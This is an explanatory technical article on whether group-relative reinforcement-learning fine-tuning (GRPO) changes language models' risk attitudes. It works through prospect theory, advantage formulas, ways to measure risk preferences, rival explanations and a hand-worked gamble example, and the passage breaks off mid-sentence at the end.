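# Testing whether reinforcement-learning fine-tuning shifts language models' risk preferences

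## Risk attitudes and group-relative rewards: the question

An agent's risk attitude is how its choices between gambles depart from picking the higher expected value, given the probabilities it believes. For example, an agent might choose between a sure $40 and a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and nothing otherwise. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50 in expectation and the sure option $40. A risk-neutral agent chooses by expected value and takes the gamble. A risk-averse agent will give up some expected value to avoid uncertainty, so it may take the $40. A risk-seeking agent will give up some expected value to get uncertainty, so it might turn down a sure $60 for the same gamble.

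The definition's reference to belief matters because a risk-neutral person who thinks the $100 has only a 30% chance values the gamble at $30 and can take the $40 instead. A language model that misreads the probability or multiplies wrongly could also take the $40 without being risk averse.

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of reasoning training. It is much less clear whether GRPO changes how a model chooses between safe and risky options. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes the effect of post-training (all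 training after the first, general stage) on risk profiles as underexplored.

### Utility and prospect theory

Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to an agent. In expected utility theory, which *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) criticizes, an agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose utility is the square root of the dollars. Then $100 has utility 10, the gamble (a 50% chance of $100) has utility 5, and the sure $40 has utility 6.3, so the agent takes the $40. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good. Here it is $25, whose square root is 5. A certainty equivalent below the gamble's expected value of $50 means the agent is risk averse, and one above it means the agent is risk seeking. We learn little about an agent's certainty equivalent from a single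 choice. For example, an agent with a certainty equivalent of $45 is mildly risk averse but still takes the gamble over $40.

People do not fit expected utility theory well. In prospect theory, the alternative that Kahneman and Tversky proposed, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point instead of as final wealth, and they weight outcomes by something other than the stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe the typical pattern. People are less sensitive to changes farther from the reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Small probabilities usually get too much weight, so people often prefer a slim chance of a large prize to its expected value in cash. Together, these tendencies produce a fourfold pattern of risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses,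 and risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses. An agent's risk attitude in prospect theory therefore depends on both the value function and the probability weights, rather than on the utility function alone as in expected utility theory.

Changing the reference point can change a person's choice even when the money and odds stay the same. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) restates the value function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's answers, in which, at the median estimates, a gain of x has value x^0.88 and a loss of x has value −2.25 × x^0.88. With unweighted probabilities and outcomes measured from zero, the gamble in the opening choice has value 28.8 and the sure $40 has value 25.7, so the person gambles. If the person instead already thinks of the $40 as theirs, keeping it has value 0. The gamble becomes a coin flip between gaining $60 and losing $40, with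 value (36.7 − 57.8) / 2, or about −10.6, so the person keeps the $40.

### The stages of training

A language model acquires its behavior in stages, any of which could change its risk attitude. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

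The next stages train on judgments of answers instead of example answers to copy. In the older method, people compare two responses to a prompt, and developers train a reward model to score responses so that the preferred one tends to score higher. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

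For mathematics and code, a fixed check can replace the learned judge. A verifier reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one, or if the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose reasoning version went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relied largely on verifier rewards. They released a saved copy of the model, called a stage checkpoint, after each stage. They also trained versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

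### What GRPO computes

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that work and often about eight elsewhere. Each answer receives a reward, and a formula turns the rewards into advantages. The advantage is the number that says how strongly training reinforces or discourages an answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

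Centering subtracts the mean reward, and scaling divides the result by the standard deviation. For example, if a verifier accepts one of four answers to a mathematics question, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so centering gives 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The four centered rewards sum to zero. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433, and scaling gives 1.73 and −0.58.

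Software differs in how it computes the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, divide the summed squared deviations by the group size before taking the square root, as above. Dividing by the group size minus one gives a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

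With verifier rewards, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. It also limits the size of each step and penalizes moving away from a reference model.

Other algorithms subtract a different baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO descends, trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward. In PPO's simplest form, the advantage is the reward minus that prediction. The second network is typically about as large as the language model, and *DeepSeekMath* dropped it to save memory and computation. Reinforce Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the *other* answers in the group. Murphy shows that the resulting advantage equals the centered reward multiplied by J/(J − 1), where J is the group size. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, centers the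 rewards but does not scale them. For the four answers above, with an invented PPO prediction of 0.4, the advantages are as follows:

| Method | Baseline | Scaling | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group mean, 0.25 | divide by 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean, 0.25 | none | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | mean of the other three | none | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| PPO | predicted reward, 0.4 | none | 0.60 | −0.40 |

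Scaling also changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 64 with one correct answer, that answer has a centered reward of 0.98 and a scaled advantage of 7.9. With 32 correct answers, each has a centered reward of 0.5 and a scaled advantage of 1. Scaling therefore increases the difference from about twofold to nearly eightfold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight on questions with little variation in correctness as a bias, but adds that a rare correct answer may be valuable to learn from.

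### Why anyone would suspect a shift

The group mean looks like the reference point that separates gains from losses in prospect theory. An answer with a reward above the mean gets a positive number and an answer with a reward below it gets a negative one, whatever the absolute rewards were.

Researchers have drawn this comparison for related methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and the clipped form of PPO belong to a family of training losses that value an output relative to a reference point. The value functions these losses imply share features such as loss aversion with the human value function. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) applies the idea to GRPO. It treats advantages as the outcomes in prospect theory and passes them through a curve that enlarges negative ones more than positive ones. This adds loss aversion, which plain GRPO lacks because it multiplies positive and negative deviations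 by the same factor. Plain GRPO therefore shares at most the reference point with prospect theory.

Experiments on people give the suspicion some support. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn by trial and error which of two symbols was better. Some pairs offered gains and others losses, with stakes of either €1 or 10 cents. The better symbol in each pair gave the good result 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Afterwards the participants chose between symbols from different pairs. The better 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents on average and the worse €1 symbol 25 cents, yet people chose the 10-cent symbol in 71% of its appearances and the €1 symbol in only 41%. Direct match-ups between symbols confirmed that people sometimes preferred the one worth less. The model that best fitted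 the choices combined absolute rewards with rewards centered and scaled within each pair.

That is a real drawback of relative learning, and *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) notes more generally that relative values can help within the original pairs but undermine choices in new contexts. The finding doesn't readily extend to GRPO, though, because Bavard and colleagues' participants misjudged which symbol had the higher average reward, which is different from disliking uncertainty. The mechanism is also disputed. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* found similar reversals, and both the range-adaptation model and a rival model based on internally generated rewards captured them adequately.

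*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* proves that, in the limit, GRPO performs like an algorithm that knows the current model's expected reward exactly. GRPO estimates this expected reward with the group mean, while PPO trains a second network to predict it. If subtracting an expected reward were enough to give a model a human-like reference point, PPO should do so too, and the suspected effect would have little to do with groups.

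### Rival causes

Suppose a model takes the sure $40 before GRPO training and the gamble afterwards. Centering is one of several possible explanations. *DeepSeekMath* divides a training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm, and all three usually change in a before-and-after comparison.

Scaling within the algorithm is another possible cause of a shift in risk preferences. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, scaling leaves only the sign of the difference between rewards, so an answer that wins by $1 gets the same advantage as one that wins by $1,000. That could favor options that win often over options that win by large amounts. They find that without scaling, the reward part of the objective matches ordinary expected reward, which is risk neutral in the reward's units.

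A shift in risk preferences may come from the reward model. If the people who compared answers preferred cautious financial advice, the reward model will score caution highly, and training with PPO or RLOO would make the language model cautious as readily as training with GRPO. The data could also cause a shift without reinforcement learning, since a model can become cautious by imitating cautious examples. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that post-training on multiple-choice questions about financial, economic and operational risks changes models' risk preferences.

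The task mix could have a subtler effect, because the tasks need not mention risk. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a blank one, guessing can't lower the reward. A model trained on thousands of such tasks might then guess more readily in other settings than one trained on tasks that penalize wrong answers.

Improved calculation is probably the easiest effect to mistake for a change of attitude. GRPO runs often use mathematics problems. In *DeepSeekMath*, the share of correct answers rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. A model may choose the gamble more often simply because it has become better at calculating that 0.5 × $100 is $50.

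### An update rule is not a preference

Even a training rule with a built-in reference point would not settle what the trained model prefers. The −0.58 in the example above is used to adjust the network's weights. The model does not receive it as an outcome to like or dislike, and it is no longer computed once training ends. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more generally that reward shapes the computations inside a network and is best not understood as a utility function that the network then holds. The theorem from Ethayarajh and colleagues has the same limit because it describes a loss function, and its "outcomes" are changes in the log-probability of a response, not dollars.

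A model could also finish training strongly loss-averse even if no training step treated losses specially, just from imitating people who write about money. For GRPO to be the cause, its updates would have to change which option the finished model picks when a prompt offers $40 or a coin flip for $100, and the change would have to carry over to gambles that were not in the training.

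## How to measure a language model's risk attitude

To learn whether training changed a model's risk attitude, researchers need a measurement that responds to changes in that attitude and not to other changes. A single choice between $40 and a 50% chance of $100 is not enough, so researchers run long series of such choices, ask for certainty equivalents (the guaranteed amount the model rates as equal to a gamble), or compare how the model treats gains and losses. With any of these methods, researchers can mistake some other change for a change in risk attitude.

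### Choices between lotteries

In economics, a lottery is a set of payoffs with stated probabilities. The simplest test asks a model to choose between a safer lottery and a riskier one, then repeats this with different numbers. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses several such series, including a series of ten pairs from a survey in Nanjing. In every pair, the safer lottery pays 2 or 1.6 and the riskier one pays 3.85 or 0.1. The chance of the higher payoff rises from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral chooser switches to the riskier lottery in the fifth pair, where its expected value first exceeds the safer one's (1.975 against 1.8), and a risk-averse chooser may switch later. In the tenth pair, the choice is between a certain 2 and a certain 3.85, so anyone who picks the 2 has probably misread the question.

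Song and colleagues told two ChatGPT models to play survey respondents of a given age, gender, education, income and city. The models' answers were more risk averse than those of the real respondents. This result reflects the models' predictions of what such people would choose, which may differ from the choices the models make without an assigned role.

Lottery choices also contain noise. Software normally draws a model's answer at random from the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get different answers. Economists describe noisy choice with a random utility model, in which the chooser adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and picks the higher total. In the common logit version, the probability of taking the safe option is

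P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (U_safe − U_gamble)))

where U is utility and s is a sensitivity parameter. The parameter s captures decisiveness, which is how reliably a model picks the option it values more. At s = 0 the model flips a coin. When s is very large, it picks the better option almost every time, even if the advantage is tiny.

It is easy to mistake a model's decisiveness for its risk attitude. With the square-root utility from the earlier example, a 50% chance of $100 has a utility of 5 and a certainty equivalent of $25. A sure $26 has a utility of 5.1, which is 0.1 higher. The model takes the $26 in 62% of trials when s = 5 and in 88% when s = 20, although its utility function is the same. The table shows how often it takes other sure amounts.

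| Sure amount | Safe choices, s = 5 | Safe choices, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 7% | under 0.1% |
| $24 | 38% | 12% |
| $25 | 50% | 50% |
| $26 | 62% | 88% |
| $30 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Suppose training raised s from 5 to 20 and did nothing else. A researcher who tested only the $26 item would report that the model had become more risk averse, while one who tested only the $24 item would report that it had become less risk averse. The model splits evenly at $25 both before and after training, so a test needs sure amounts above and below that amount. Researchers can also estimate utility and decisiveness together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with ten established choice instruments and five new ones, and maps them all onto one utility function.

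Even when risk aversion and noise are estimated jointly, the fitted model can predict that the more risk-averse chooser will take the safe option less often at some stakes. In an example from Sung and Wincelberg's *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), Anne is more risk averse and less noisy than Bob. She takes a sure $8 over an even chance of $4 or $12 in 60% of trials, and he does so in 57%. If every payoff triples, the same fitted formulas predict 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob. Anne's utility function flattens faster, so tripling the payoffs multiplies her utility differences by about 1.25 and Bob's by about 2.16, and larger differences make choices more reliable. Sung and Wincelberg prove that the most popular utility formulas produce such reversals under a very broad class of noise. Tests before and after training should therefore use the same stakes, preferably of several sizes.

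### Reading preferences from internal scores

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can examine the scores behind the model's choices as well as the choices themselves. Before the software draws the next token, the model gives every candidate token a numerical score, called a logit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the standard rule for turning these scores into probabilities has exactly the form of the logit choice model. If a model must answer with the single letter A or B, researchers can therefore use the gap between the two letters' scores as a measure of s × (U_A − U_B).

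They tested twelve models. For seven open-weight models they read the scores directly. For five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google they estimated preferences from sampled answers, 20 per question. Each question offered two investment portfolios and gave the expected return μ and standard deviation σ of each, in percent. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

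so a positive β means risk aversion. For example, one portfolio might offer an 8% return with a standard deviation of 10% and another a 12% return with a standard deviation of 25%. The second has 4 points more return, and its term in brackets is 605 higher (769 against 164). A chooser is indifferent if β = 4/605, or about 0.0066. Qwen 3 (8B), with an estimated β of 0.003, would favor the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 (8B), at 0.011, the safer one.

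All twelve models had a positive β. The largest estimate was nearly four times the smallest, while decisiveness varied by a factor of almost forty, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.48 for Gemma 4 (31B). At those values, Gemma would pick a portfolio worth one unit of utility more than the alternative 81% of the time, and Llama would pick it 51% of the time. A difference in how often the two models choose the safer portfolio would therefore mostly reflect a difference in decisiveness.

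The method can recover a known β. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) toward a β of 0.0045 and estimated 0.00456 from portfolio choices that were not in the training data. For a second version with a target of 0.0001, they estimated 0.000087.

The models' original preferences were less consistent. When both letters described the same portfolio, a model should have split its probability evenly between them. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest, with a split of about 58 to 42, but Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet favored one letter almost every time. Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others should not have changed the odds between those two, but it did in every model, most of all in Gemma 4.

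The estimates also depended on the prompt's wording. Buchanan and Foster gave the open-weight models the same portfolios in three phrasings. For Llama 3.1 (8B), β was 0.0091 in the original wording, 0.00015 in a compact table and 0.0058 in a neutral rewrite. The highest of these estimates is about 60 times the lowest, whereas the spread across all twelve models was only fourfold. The finding of risk aversion looks fairly solid, since β stayed positive in every wording, but its size is much less certain. A researcher who changed the prompt between two tests could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a large training effect.

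### Certainty equivalents

A certainty equivalent, the sure amount a model would accept instead of a gamble, is easier to interpret than a choice rate because it is an amount of money. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates it by telling a model that it has $100 and asking for the most it would pay to play a gamble. A loss-averse model may name a price below its certainty equivalent because the price comes out of money it already has.

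A price list gets the same information from choices. The gamble stays fixed while the sure amount rises from row to row, say from $10 to $90 in steps of $10. If a model chooses the gamble when the sure amount is $30 or less and the cash when it is $40 or more, its certainty equivalent is between $30 and $40. Step-by-step narrowing needs fewer questions because each answer determines the next question. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) uses data from people who priced up to 165 gambles this way.

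Constant absolute risk aversion gives a worked example. It is a utility function under which an agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money it already has. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the form

u(x) = −e^(−αx), with certainty equivalent −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

where E is the average over outcomes X and α sets the strength of risk aversion. With α = 0.01 per dollar and an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684. Its natural logarithm is −0.38, so the certainty equivalent is about $38. The agent takes the gamble over a sure $37 and refuses it for a sure $39.

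Narrowing would find this certainty equivalent quickly. The agent takes a sure $50, then prefers the gamble to $25 and to $37.50, then takes $43.75, $40.63 and $39.06. These six choices place the certainty equivalent between $37.50 and $39.06. But if noise had made the agent refuse the first $50, the search would have moved above $50 and stayed there. A price list with repeated questions takes more queries but can still give a good estimate after a wrong answer.

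The method can also fail in ways specific to language models. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) discusses a two-round version of the list, in which the first round uses widely spaced amounts and the second uses evenly spaced amounts within the remaining range. GPT-4o often misread the size of negative amounts. When the researchers tried to change the model's personality traits, it often accepted or rejected every amount on the list, so they could not find a certainty equivalent.

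Choices and valuations can also disagree. In most experiments, people choose the safer option more often than their stated valuations would suggest, and some researchers took this as evidence that people have no stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise alone can produce the gap. Suppose an agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is $45 in both tasks, but its answers are noisier when it chooses than when it states a value. It might state a value below $40 only 5% of the time and still take a sure $40 over the gamble in 40% of direct choices.

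O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalyzed 747 experiments and found 80–90% of them consistent with stable preferences on this kind of test. When they used richer data that linked each person's choices to their valuations, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings. The deviations had no consistent direction. Choices tended to make people look more risk averse than valuations did when the options were a sure amount and a two-outcome lottery, but less risk averse when the lottery had three outcomes.

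There is less evidence on models, but it points to a similar problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks models for the most a user would pay for an item, and separately for the price change that would make the user indifferent between two offers. The two sets of answers are inconsistent. Comparing price-list answers before training with direct choices after it would therefore be a poor way to measure the effect of training, even if both methods are sound.

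### Gains, losses and reference points

Group-relative training may give a model a reference point, so tests that vary gains and losses matter most here. Researchers use "framing" for several of these tests, which measure different things.

Verbal reframing changes the wording of a question without changing the facts. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, rewrites a choice between treatment programs that originally states how many people "are saved". Wording can have a large effect. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a voting dilemma in which everyone who picks A survives, and those who pick B die unless enough others also pick B. One version stressed the individual's survival and the other the group's. B made up 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second.

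This shows that models are sensitive to wording, but it provides little evidence about their risk attitude. The dilemma gives no odds, so a model has to predict how others will vote, and the wording may change that prediction. The first version also states that A is safe, which the reader has to infer in the second.

Mixed gambles set a possible gain against a possible loss. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lets models choose between $0 for certain and a coin flip that wins G or loses L, and varies both amounts over a grid. A model that weights losses λ times as heavily as gains accepts the flip if G is greater than λ × L, so λ is the ratio G/L at which it switches from rejecting to accepting. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, use a simple version. If a model will risk $4 to win $6 but won't risk $5, then λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and they take the midpoint,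 1.35.

That calculation attributes all reluctance to loss aversion, which is reasonable only for small stakes. For example, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion and α = 0.01 has no reference point and no special dislike of losses. Yet it accepts a coin flip that wins $100 only if the possible loss is at most $49, which gives an apparent λ of about 2. If the prize is $6, it accepts losses up to $5.66, and the apparent λ is 1.06.

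Choices that involve only losses can't reveal λ. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options, so a higher λ widens the difference between them without changing their ranking, just as greater decisiveness would. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that a fit to such choices recovers only the product of loss aversion and decisiveness. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that when researchers fit all types of gamble together, λ partly reflects how consistently the model chooses among losses. A training method that changed this consistency could therefore appear to change loss aversion.

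Mirrored pairs reverse the sign of every payoff. A choice between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 becomes a choice between a sure loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100. Translated pairs add the same constant to every payoff. Subtracting $40 from each payoff in a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 gives a choice between a sure $0 and an even chance of winning $60 or losing $40. The table shows what three choosers would do. The prospect-theory chooser uses the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, without probability weighting.

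| Choice | Risk neutral | Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $50, or even chance of gaining $100 | indifferent | sure amount | sure amount |
| Lose $50, or even chance of losing $100 | indifferent | sure amount | gamble |
| Gain $40, or even chance of gaining $100 | gamble | sure amount | gamble |
| Nothing, or even chance of +$60 or −$40 | gamble | nothing | nothing |

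The mirrored pair tests for the reflection effect, in which a chooser is risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. Only the prospect-theory chooser shows this effect. The pair reveals whether the value function curves in opposite directions above and below zero, but it doesn't measure how much steeper the function is for losses.

The translated pair, which subtracts the same amount from every payoff, tests whether a model's choices depend on where zero falls. The prospect-theory chooser gambles on the $100 but refuses the same gamble once it includes a loss. Centering also subtracts a constant from every reward in a group, so this is the behavioral test that most closely matches the suspected effect.

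A model can change its answer without having a reference point, though. An agent with square-root utility prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 is added to every outcome, the choice is between a sure $140, with utility 11.8, and an even chance of $200 or $100, with expected utility 12.1. The agent now gambles because it is less risk averse at higher amounts of money. To rule out this explanation, the tester can instead give the model $40 first and then offer a coin flip that adds $60 or takes the $40 away. The possible final amounts are still $40, $100 and nothing, so only the starting point differs. A model that changes its answer here, in several wordings, is probably judging outcomes from a reference point.

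### Believed risk and copied answers

Stated probabilities make these tests easier to interpret, but many real decisions come without them. In those cases, a model may act cautiously because its estimate of the danger is pessimistic, not because it is risk-averse.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, try to separate perceived danger from willingness to take risks. They had six models and 100 people steer a drone through hidden wind, assign urgency levels to simulated patients, and invest in an uncertain market. In each task, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and took an action, which the researchers sorted into five levels from cautious to aggressive. They then fitted a curve relating the action level to the danger rating. The curve's average height measures how aggressively a participant acts across all levels of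 perceived danger, and its slope parameter measures how strongly the action responds to the rating.

Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks when ranked by average height. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models covered a narrower range than the people did. The ranking by slope, which is closer to decisiveness, changed across tasks.

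This is a clear improvement on counting cautious actions, but the curves probably mix risk attitude with other factors. Participants rated the drone's environment after flying through it, so the rating may reflect how the flight went. In the medical task, underestimating urgency was worse than overestimating it, so even a risk-neutral agent should lean toward caution. Five models is also a small sample, especially with the one that didn't fit removed.

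*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates belief from payoffs more strictly. It measures the model's probability for an event in a separate conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs, and averages five answers. The decisions that follow all have the same break-even probability. If that is 25%, for instance, one decision might be whether to pay 100 for insurance that pays out 400 if the event happens, and another whether to stake 100 on the event for a net win of 300. A risk-neutral agent does both if it thinks the event more likely than 25%. A model that puts the event at 30% but buys the insurance and refuses the bet looks risk averse, and pessimism about the event can't explain both choices.

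A model may also repeat an answer from text about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about an invented experiment, then offered them the same coin flips, each with a possible win of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and $7. In one version of the experiment, most participants had refused to risk $5 to win $6, while in the other, most had accepted even when they could lose $6. Qwen's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.74 after the first version and about 0.93 after the second. GPT-4o's differed less, at about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the number of participants in the invented experiment from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

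Real research had the same effect. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper in the prompt. It was 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a review that put human loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read one that put it at 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers on bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which tested text in the prompt, not in the training data. The prompt also told the models to use only the information provided, so they may partly have been following that instruction. Still, a loss-aversion estimate that changes this easily may reflect what a model has read as much as what its training rewarded.

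### Controls

The most basic control is to swap the order of the options. Suppose a model's scores favor A by 3 when A is the safe option, and by 1 when A is the gamble. A preference of 2 for the letter A and of 1 for safety explains both results. Buchanan and Foster recover the safety preference as half the difference between the two score gaps, (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Averaging choice rates over both orders works less well because position bias still affects the average. This model takes the safe option 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, an average of 61%, but with the same safety preference and no position bias it would do so 73% of the time. Training that only reduced position bias would therefore change the averaged rate.

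Test items with new amounts and probabilities make it harder for a model to repeat a published answer. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), for example, uses a public set of 4,459 certainty equivalents from 179 people and warns that language models may have seen it. New items can't remove a general tendency to answer as people do in the literature.

A test can include dominated options, which are worse than the alternative in every respect, to detect gross misreading. A perfect score on them doesn't mean that a model's closer choices are free of bias. The seven open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested chose the better portfolio in all 1,260 comparisons with a dominated option, but position alone decided 14% of the comparisons in which higher return came with higher risk and 42% of those between about equally good portfolios.

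Choosing a 12% chance of a prize over an 8% chance of the same prize doesn't show that a model can multiply, because the comparison takes no calculation. To check its arithmetic, researchers can ask the model for the expected value of each lottery in a separate conversation. They can then compare choices only on lotteries that the model calculates correctly both before and after training. They can also print the expected values in the prompt. If a shift toward gambling disappears with the values printed, better arithmetic is a likelier explanation than a change in risk attitude.

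Finally, a model's choice rate can be estimated from sampled answers or from its internal scores, which are the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. With 20 samples, an observed choice rate of 62% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and reducing that to 2.4 points takes around 400 samples. Scores avoid sampling error, but they cover only the next token, which may not be one of the permitted answers. Llama 3.1 (70B), for example, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted letters.

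Scores taken before any reasoning may also misrepresent a model that reasons before it answers. When Buchanan and Foster let four models explain themselves before answering, decisiveness rose in all four, while estimated risk aversion fell in two and rose in two. GRPO often trains models to write out their reasoning, so a test that compares a model before and after fine-tuning needs both sampled answers with reasoning and scores without it.

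## A gamble trained with group-relative rewards, worked by hand

Suppose a prompt offers a model a sure reward of 0.4 or a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.45 and nothing otherwise. The model answers several times, choosing one option each time, and each answer receives the reward from the option it chose. The gamble's expected reward is 0.45, so a risk-neutral agent slightly prefers it. This section works out whether GRPO pushes the model toward the gamble or away from it. The general results come from published papers, which are named where they are used, and the numbers for particular gambles are original calculations from those results.

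Let π be the probability that the model currently gambles, and let θ be a number inside the model that increases π when raised. Each answer pushes θ by its advantage times a slope, the rate at which the log-probability of that answer rises with θ. If π is the standard logistic function of θ, the slope is 1 − π for an answer that gambles and −π for one that takes the sure reward. If the model gambles a quarter of the time, the slopes are 0.75 and −0.25.

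### Centering follows expected value

The average slope is always zero. In the example, it is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0. Subtracting any constant from every reward therefore leaves the average push unchanged. *SocialRL* (2026) gives a short proof for any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer. The probabilities of all answers must sum to 1, so a change in θ that raises some of them must lower others by the same total amount.

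The group mean is not quite a constant of this kind because it includes the answer's own reward. An answer in a group of size G has 1/G of its own reward subtracted from it, so it keeps a fraction 1 − 1/G. The other answers' rewards cancel on average. Vojnovic and Yun derive the same factor for centered rewards in general. For the gamble, the average push is

(1 − 1/G) × π(1 − π) × (expected value of the gamble − sure reward)

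The first two factors are positive, so the sign depends only on which option has the higher expected value. Here the last factor is 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05, so training favors the gamble at every group size. The group mean affects the push's noise and, slightly, its size, but not its direction.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this cancellation requires each reward to depend only on its own answer. If a judge ranks the answers in a group, one answer can lower another's reward, and subtracting the mean changes what the model learns. Suppose a judge compares two answers and gives 1 to the one that earned more and 0 to the other. The gamble beats the sure reward 45% of the time, so its average centered reward is 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.55 × 0.5 = −0.05. Centering now favors the sure reward because the ranking ignores the sizes of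 the payoffs.

Discarding groups whose rewards are all equal is less of a problem here. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that centered advantages are biased within the remaining groups, which affects how well they reflect easy and hard prompts. But the discarded groups would not have pushed θ anyway, so on a single prompt, removing them changes only the size of the average push.

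### Scaling in groups of two

In a group of two, scaling preserves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Each reward deviates from the mean by half the difference, and the standard deviation is also half the difference, so the higher reward becomes +1 and the lower one −1. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that, for groups of two, GRPO's reward term depends only on how often one answer beats another.

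A pair of answers changes the model's probability of gambling only if one answer gambles and the other doesn't. If both gamble, and one wins while the other loses, their advantages are +1 and −1 but their slopes are the same, so the two updates cancel.

In a mixed pair, the gamble wins with probability 0.45. Its centered reward is then (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. When it loses, its centered reward is (0 − 0.4)/2 = −0.2. The averages under the two formulas are

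centering: 0.45 × 0.3 − 0.55 × 0.2 = +0.025

scaling: 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 1 = −0.10

Centering favors the gamble because its wins are larger than its losses, even though it loses slightly more often than it wins. Scaling removes this difference in size, so it favors the sure reward.

The effect could be large even though the two options are nearly equal in value. Vojnovic and Yun work out where training settles once GRPO's penalty for leaving the reference model balances the reward. In groups of two, the option that wins more often ends up with probability

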